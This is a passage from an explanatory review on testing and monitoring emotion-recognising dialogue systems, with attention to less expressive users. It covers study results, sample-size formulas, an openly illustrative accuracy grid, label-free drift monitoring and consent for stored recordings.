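A dialogue model that produces speech directly has no explicit step for applying these rules. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds one by letting the model accept an optional line in its instructions that gives the user's valence and arousal, each from −1 to 1. The values can come from a face classifier, body sensors, a text description or a control in the interface.

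When a classifier supplies the estimate, the software averages the coordinates of the possible emotions, weighted by their probabilities:

estimate = Σ p(i) × coordinates of emotion i

Averaging the possible emotions, weighted by their probabilities, makes the response milder when the reading is uncertain. Suppose anger has a valence of −0.6 and an arousal of 0.8, and neutral is 0 on both. A 50 per cent chance of anger, with neutral otherwise, gives −0.3 and 0.4, while a 12 per cent chance gives −0.07 and 0.1, which is almost neutral. Averaging fails when the likely emotions are opposites, because an even split between delight and despair also gives a nearly neutral valence.

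The training data include 6,000 examples for quiet speech. The researchers wrote 500 emotionally neutral queries and paired each with 12 responses, one for each target emotion, so the model had to learn from the valence and arousal values alone which response to give. Another 12,000 examples have expressive speech. The researchers left the values out of a third of the examples whose speech wasn't neutral, so that the model also learned to work from the voice alone.

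An automatic judge, Qwen3-Omni, scored how well responses suited the user's emotion, from 1 to 5. The queries were neutral in these tests, and the score depended strongly on whether the model received an estimate:

| Source of the estimate | With the estimate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Face pictures | 3.64 | 1.92 |
| Live video of faces | 3.39 | 1.98 |
| Text description | 3.57 | 1.63 |
| Brain activity (EEG) | 3.14 | 1.75 |
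| Heart activity (ECG) | 2.76 | 1.84 |

The low scores without an emotion estimate are unsurprising, since neutral speech doesn't reveal the emotion the judge was looking for. The table does show that Sympatheia uses the extra input. On neutral queries, it scored 4.37 when given the correct emotion, compared with 3.64 for the best of six other models. Those models received an emotion word instead of coordinates, and the queries resembled Sympatheia's training data. Twenty human raters also rated its responses highest, at 3.86 compared with 3.32 for the next best model.

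Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both coordinates of the estimate lowered the score from 4.32 to 3.79, and noise of 0.5 lowered it to 3.30. A less expressive user causes a consistent error rather than a random one, because a face model will place her near neutral every time. The live video test couldn't detect this error because its 10 participants acted the emotions on request. The text route looks more promising for someone with a still face, because the product can ask her how she feels and pass on the answer.

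The user's tone can also change parts of a model's behaviour that have nothing obvious to do with emotion. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoleBreak*, tested whether spoken dialogue models keep to an assigned role over conversations averaging about 22 turns. For one model, PersonaPlex, they kept the user's words the same and changed only the tone. The scores are percentages of criteria met:

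| User's tone | Keeping to the role | Safety | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50.6 | 34.5 | 31.9 |
| Angry | 56.0 | 36.5 | 33.2 |
| Sad | 50.4 | 36.3 | 29.6 |
| Happy | 54.6 | 39.0 | 33.8 |

PersonaPlex's role score varied by up to 5.6 points with the user's tone, its safety score by up to 4.5 and its interaction score by up to 4.2. Safety was lowest for neutral speech, which would be worrying for users with level voices if it held for other models. However, PersonaPlex was the weakest of the nine systems on most measures, and the paper gives no margins of error. The emotion in the model's own voice hardly changed with the user's tone.

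Both projects rely largely on synthetic speech. Software generated all of Sympatheia's training speech, though its tests included some real neutral queries and the live recordings. In RoleBreak, a voice-cloning system produced every user turn from samples of real speakers. Unlike a synthetic voice instructed to sound neutral, a quiet user's voice may contain faint traces of real feeling. Neither project shows how a dialogue model would respond to those traces.

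## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Before release, a developer can test the finished system on people like its future users, including enough quiet ones to measure how well it works for them.

### Recruiting and recording

Test users should come from the people the product will serve, such as a company's own callers or the patients on a particular ward, even though colleagues and students are easier to find. People with acting experience may be easier for the software to read. *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (2026) describes software that recognises emotion from tiny eye movements. It was more accurate for people with acting experience than for people without it, even though the researchers trained and tested it on each group separately.

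Screening rules can unintentionally exclude less expressive users. Dragut and colleagues accepted only people with no known cognitive impairment or neurological disorder, which rules out anyone with Parkinson's disease. That is reasonable for a first study, but developers of a robot for older patients must test it on people with these conditions. Volunteers may also be more expressive than people who decline to be filmed, so the developer should measure the first volunteers' expressivity and keep recruiting until the less expressive end of the range is well covered.

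The recordings should come from the product, with its own camera, microphone and dialogue. The software should save exactly what the model received at each turn, so that the developer can replay the same turns with a channel removed or damaged. Replaying turns tests only the model's readings, because the user's next answer can't change. A few live sessions with the camera covered would show how well the conversation works without video.

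No test user should appear in the training data, because testing on speakers the system was trained on inflates the results, as Baah-Mensah and Owusu found. The test can include a personal baseline if the product would have one, but the turns used for the baseline can't also be used as test turns.

### Two sets of labels

Before they see the system's estimate, users should report how they feel. Asking five times in each of four sessions gives 20 labelled turns per user. At least three observers should label the same turns without seeing the self-reports.

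Observers also need the same background information for every user. In *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025), people judged emotion from a face, from a description of the situation, or from both. For the most expressive faces, 82 per cent of the judgements based on both were closer to the face-only judgements than to the situation-only ones. For the least expressive faces, the situation had as much influence as the face. Labels for less expressive users therefore depend more on what observers know about the conversation.

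The developer should never merge observers' labels with speakers' own, because a model can match one set and fail on the other. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' labels for podcasts and tested them on MuSE, a collection of two-minute monologues whose speakers rated their own feelings straight afterwards. For arousal, the voice model's concordance correlation was 0.48 with the observers' ratings and 0.03 with the speakers'. The observers' ratings had no positive agreement with the speakers' either (−0.04), so a model that copied the observers perfectly would have matched the speakers no better.

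For valence, two text models scored 0.62 and 0.64 against observers' ratings and about 0.31 against speakers' own. A language model's agreement reached 0.8 on the monologues rated most personally significant, compared with about zero on the least significant. The same model had rated the significance, so the size of this effect needs checking. Even so, a test consisting only of small talk could underestimate how well a system works in serious conversations.

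Improving a model's agreement with observers can make it worse at recognising what users feel. Suppose a quiet user reports being happy in 40 of 100 turns and neutral in the rest, but observers label only 10 of those 40 turns happy and every other turn neutral. An older model labels 25 turns happy, including 20 of her 40 and 8 of the observers' 10. It agrees with the observers on 81 turns and with her on 75. A newer model agrees with the observers on all 100 turns but with her on only 70. It misses all 12 of the happy turns that the older model detected and the observers did not.

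Customer service has the same problem. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants and outside annotators both labelled the participants' messages to a simulated service. Some messages that participants marked as annoyed looked neutral to the annotators. Broader categories may not help much. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) reports that annotators still struggled to match people's own labels after the researchers merged 28 emotions into seven groups.

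The timing of self-reports also matters. On IEMOCAP, where speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, agreement with observers was 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay probably explains why agreement was higher than on MuSE. People watching themselves on video may partly be judging what they showed, so a product meant to track feelings needs self-reports made at the time.

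### How many users

Twenty turns from one user contain less information than one turn from each of 20 users, because a model tends to be consistently right or wrong about the same person. In an extreme case from *Test-Time Adaptation via Cache Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition in Videos* (2026), most methods had an F1 close to 100 per cent for one person but only about 40 per cent for another, whose neutral and pained faces looked alike. *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (2025) also found large differences between users in how accurately software judged sentiment from their words.

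*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a formula for the effective sample size:

effective turns = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of turns, m is the number per user and ρ is the correlation between results from the same user. With 50 users, 20 turns each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor, known as the *design effect*, is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The 1,000 turns therefore count as about 149. For an accuracy of 60 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is

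1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 149) = 0.079

or about 8 points. Treating the turns as independent would give a margin of 3 points, which is far too optimistic.

Recording more turns from the same people barely helps:

| Users | Turns each | Total turns | Effective turns | Margin at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 | 8 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 163 | 8 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 5 points |
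| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 597 | 4 points |

The correlation is rarely known in advance, so *Model validation in machine learning* recommends judging sample size mainly by the number of people. For 50 users, that gives a cautious margin of error of 14 percentage points.

After the test, the developer can calculate the uncertainty directly from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the *clustered standard error*:

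clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − mean)(s_j − mean)

Here n is the number of turns and s is 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one. The sum covers every ordered pair of different turns from the same user. If readings of a user's turns tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the margin grows.

Measuring results for subgroups requires more people. A quarter of 50 users is only 12 or 13, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points. Reducing that margin to 8 points in each quarter takes about 200 users with 20 turns each. A developer who can recruit only 50 users should compare two halves instead, with a margin of about 11 points for each half.

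### Accuracy by expressivity and channel

The main result should be a grid of accuracy scores. The rows divide users into quarters by expressivity, measured from a part of the session that isn't in the test. The columns cover every channel working, each channel missing in turn, and each channel noisy in turn. Because a user can have a still face and a lively voice, separate grids for facial and vocal expressivity are useful.

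The numbers below are invented for illustration. They describe a companion robot tested on 200 users, sorted by facial expressivity and scored against their self-reports, in per cent:

| Users | All channels | No face | No voice | No words | Noisy face | Noisy voice | Noisy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least expressive quarter | 51 | 61 | 49 | 46 | 57 | 50 | 47 |
| Second quarter | 69 | 65 | 67 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 66 |
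| Third quarter | 77 | 70 | 75 | 73 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| Most expressive quarter | 87 | 76 | 85 | 81 | 80 | 86 | 84 |
| Average | 71 | 68 | 69 | 66 | 69 | 70 | 68 |

Models trained on one channel each provide the comparison:

| Users | Most common answer | Face only | Voice only | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least expressive quarter | 50 | 46 | 52 | 60 |
| Second quarter | 50 | 58 | 60 | 62 |
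| Third quarter | 50 | 68 | 66 | 64 |
| Most expressive quarter | 50 | 78 | 72 | 66 |

On average, the full system scores 71 per cent, 21 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer, and it loses at most 5 points when a channel is missing. For the least expressive quarter of users, however, it barely beats that baseline and scores 9 points lower than the words alone. Removing the face raises accuracy for this group by 10 points. Adding noise to the picture also helps, presumably because the model then relies less on the picture.

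"No voice" here means that the model receives a transcript but no audio. A broken microphone would remove both voice and words, so that combination should have its own column.

The noisy columns should use the kinds of damage the product will encounter, at several strengths. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 multimodal models on 273 questions about recordings. They damaged the text, picture or sound but kept it understandable to people. Heavy visual noise lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84 to 74 per cent, but low resolution made almost no difference. When the picture was already very noisy, all 14 models did worse with lightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text, so a developer who tested only the heaviest damage could miss the lowest scores.

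Kang and colleagues also measure how much accuracy changes when a damaged channel is removed. If accuracy rises, the product should drop the channel when it detects that kind of damage.

### Pass criteria

The developer should set the criteria before seeing any results. A reasonable set is:

1. In every cell, the system beats the most common answer by more than the margin of error.
2. In every cell, it matches or beats the best single channel that is still intact.
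3. With all channels working, the worst quarter is no more than 15 points below the average.
4. In every cell, average confidence is within 5 points of accuracy, so confidence falls as the inputs get weaker.

The robot fails the first three because its 51 per cent is too close to 50, well below the 60 per cent for words alone, and 20 points below the average.

The second comparison should use the same turns for both models, which makes the estimated difference more precise. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20 per cent of turns, the 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points with 149 effective turns, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But with 28 cells, one or two could fail by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. A developer could apply a standard correction for multiple comparisons, as Kang and colleagues do.

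Li, Chen and Han (2025), in *SimMLM*, build a rule like the second criterion into training. Their model incurs a penalty when its error with more channels is larger than its error with fewer:

penalty = max(0, error with more channels − error with fewer)

The penalty was tested on brain scans, food pictures and digits, under the assumption that every channel is informative. That assumption fails for a less expressive user's face, so the penalty would be useful here only if the training data included such users.

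The fourth criterion is easy to overlook. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reviews methods for handling missing channels and finds that none of the studies checked whether confidence stayed calibrated when a channel was removed.

For each important state, such as low mood in patients, the developer should also report the share of cases the system detects and set a minimum share for the least expressive quarter of users.

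In this example, the obvious repair is for the system to ignore the faces of the least expressive users. That would raise accuracy for these users to 61 per cent and the average to 73.5 per cent, which would meet the third criterion. Because the test results suggested the repair, the developer needs to test it on new users to confirm that it works.

Dialogue models that don't output emotion labels need to be tested on their behaviour. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) combines neutral and frustrated wording with neutral and frustrated voices, then measures separately whether a model detects the frustration and whether it uses that information. A developer could add a third, faintly frustrated voice recorded from quiet users.

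### What published evaluations disclose about users

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a field test of PAIR, an emotional-support companion. In their daily lives, 19 people completed 1,093 sessions with it over 14 days. Participants rated their feelings before seeing any estimate from PAIR. Its estimates correlated with their ratings at 0.67 for valence but only 0.24 for arousal.

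PAIR converted speech to text before estimating emotion, so it used neither tone of voice nor facial expression. This may explain its weak result for arousal. Eight of the 19 participants said it misjudged how strongly they felt.

Quan and colleagues studied 19 people aged 18 to 33, of whom 13 were women, 15 were Asian, and most knew AI tools well. They excluded people receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment. They also measured *expressive suppression*, the habit of hiding one's feelings, which averaged 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The main accuracy figures combine all participants. Breaking them down by suppression score would be a useful next step, although the sample is too small for a firm answer.

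Other evaluations provide less information about the people a product would serve:

- Dragut and colleagues report their robot's accuracy only for the whole group, despite its wide range of ages.
- Dindar and colleagues recruited only native English speakers in the United States to rate Sympatheia's replies. They told the raters what the user felt, so the scores don't show whether real users felt understood.
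- *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* could compare only men and women, because the five collections recorded age and ethnic background inconsistently or not at all. AFFDEX recognised disgust in 40 per cent of men's clips and 8 per cent of women's, with 25 clips in each group.

User satisfaction is a poor substitute for these comparisons. People in the robot study rated the robot's understanding of their emotions at 3.6 out of 5 after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second, even though its face readings were mostly wrong. PAIR's users gave it at least 5 out of 7 for understanding in 96 per cent of sessions, and these ratings were almost unrelated to the size of its errors.

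### Monitoring without labels

After release, the developer rarely knows what users actually felt. Several signals are available without labels, but each one has blind spots:

| Signal | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivity measures | The product has quieter or livelier users than the test did | The same expressions now mean something different |
| Share of each predicted state | The model is drifting, or users' moods have changed | Errors that cancel out, or a model that was always wrong about quiet users |
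| Abstention rate | Inputs have become harder to read | Confident mistakes |
| User corrections | The system is misreading people who speak up | People who don't bother to correct it |
| Abandoned dialogues | Users are frustrated | People who stay out of politeness or need |

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) names the *population stability index* as a popular measure of drift:

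index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose each of the four expressivity groups made up 25 per cent of users in the test, but the shares are now 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent, from least to most expressive. The index is 0.13, a moderate change by a common rule of thumb. If accuracy within each group is unchanged, the robot's average accuracy has fallen from 71 to about 66 per cent.

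*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that many monitoring methods raise false alarms when the data drift but accuracy doesn't change. For example, a new camera could shift every facial measurement without making the system's readings less accurate. All of these signals should be tracked separately for each expressivity group, since an alarm in one group is easier to investigate than a change in the average.

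PAIR's results show why corrections and usage are hard to interpret. The system asked for a correction only when a user rated its understanding at 4 or below, and 4 per cent of sessions included one. Nine participants described corrections that didn't last, or said they eventually stopped making them. A falling correction rate could therefore mean that the system has improved or that users have given up.

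*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper on the same deployment, reports that users' input per turn also fell by about 4 per cent a day, while ratings of helpfulness rose. Some users had learned to be concise, but one shared less because the advice was repetitive. Shorter input also gives the model less information, which could matter most for people who express themselves most clearly in words.

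Some labels are therefore still necessary. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a large unlabelled sample with a small labelled one. Suppose an automatic judge estimates that the robot misread 20 per cent of 10,000 recent turns. On 200 turns that users labelled themselves, the judge's estimate is 18 per cent, but the true figure is 27 per cent. Adding the 9-point difference to the original 20 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 29 per cent. The 200 turns should come from many different users, for the same reason as in the acceptance test.

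*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) argues that choosing which cases to label makes better use of a small labeling budget. Labeling only the turns where the model has low confidence would miss its high-confidence mistakes about still faces. It seems better to label a fixed number of random turns from each expressivity group, then weight each group's results by its size.

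### Consent and storage

Most of this monitoring doesn't require recordings. The product can calculate expressivity measures and predictions on the device and send only totals. PAIR transcribed speech in the browser and stored no raw audio. Without recordings, however, nobody can later check whether a user's tone contradicted her words, so a developer who wants to audit voice or face readings has to keep some.

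Users should be able to agree separately to live analysis, storage, human labelling and use in training, and the product should still work for someone who refuses storage. Quan and colleagues recommend letting users choose session-only use, set how long the system keeps their information, and delete it from summaries as well as the original record. For face and voice data, deletion should also cover the emotion features, which can identify people, and copies in test sets.

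Expressivity scores also need protection, because a score that falls over several months could reflect Parkinson's disease or depression. Users who agreed to a friendlier robot may not have agreed to that kind of health monitoring.

If quiet users are more likely to refuse storage of their recordings, the stored recordings will make the system look better than it is. Where users allow it, the developer can compare the expressivity totals of those who consent to storage and those who refuse, and recruit more quiet users for the next test if the totals differ.
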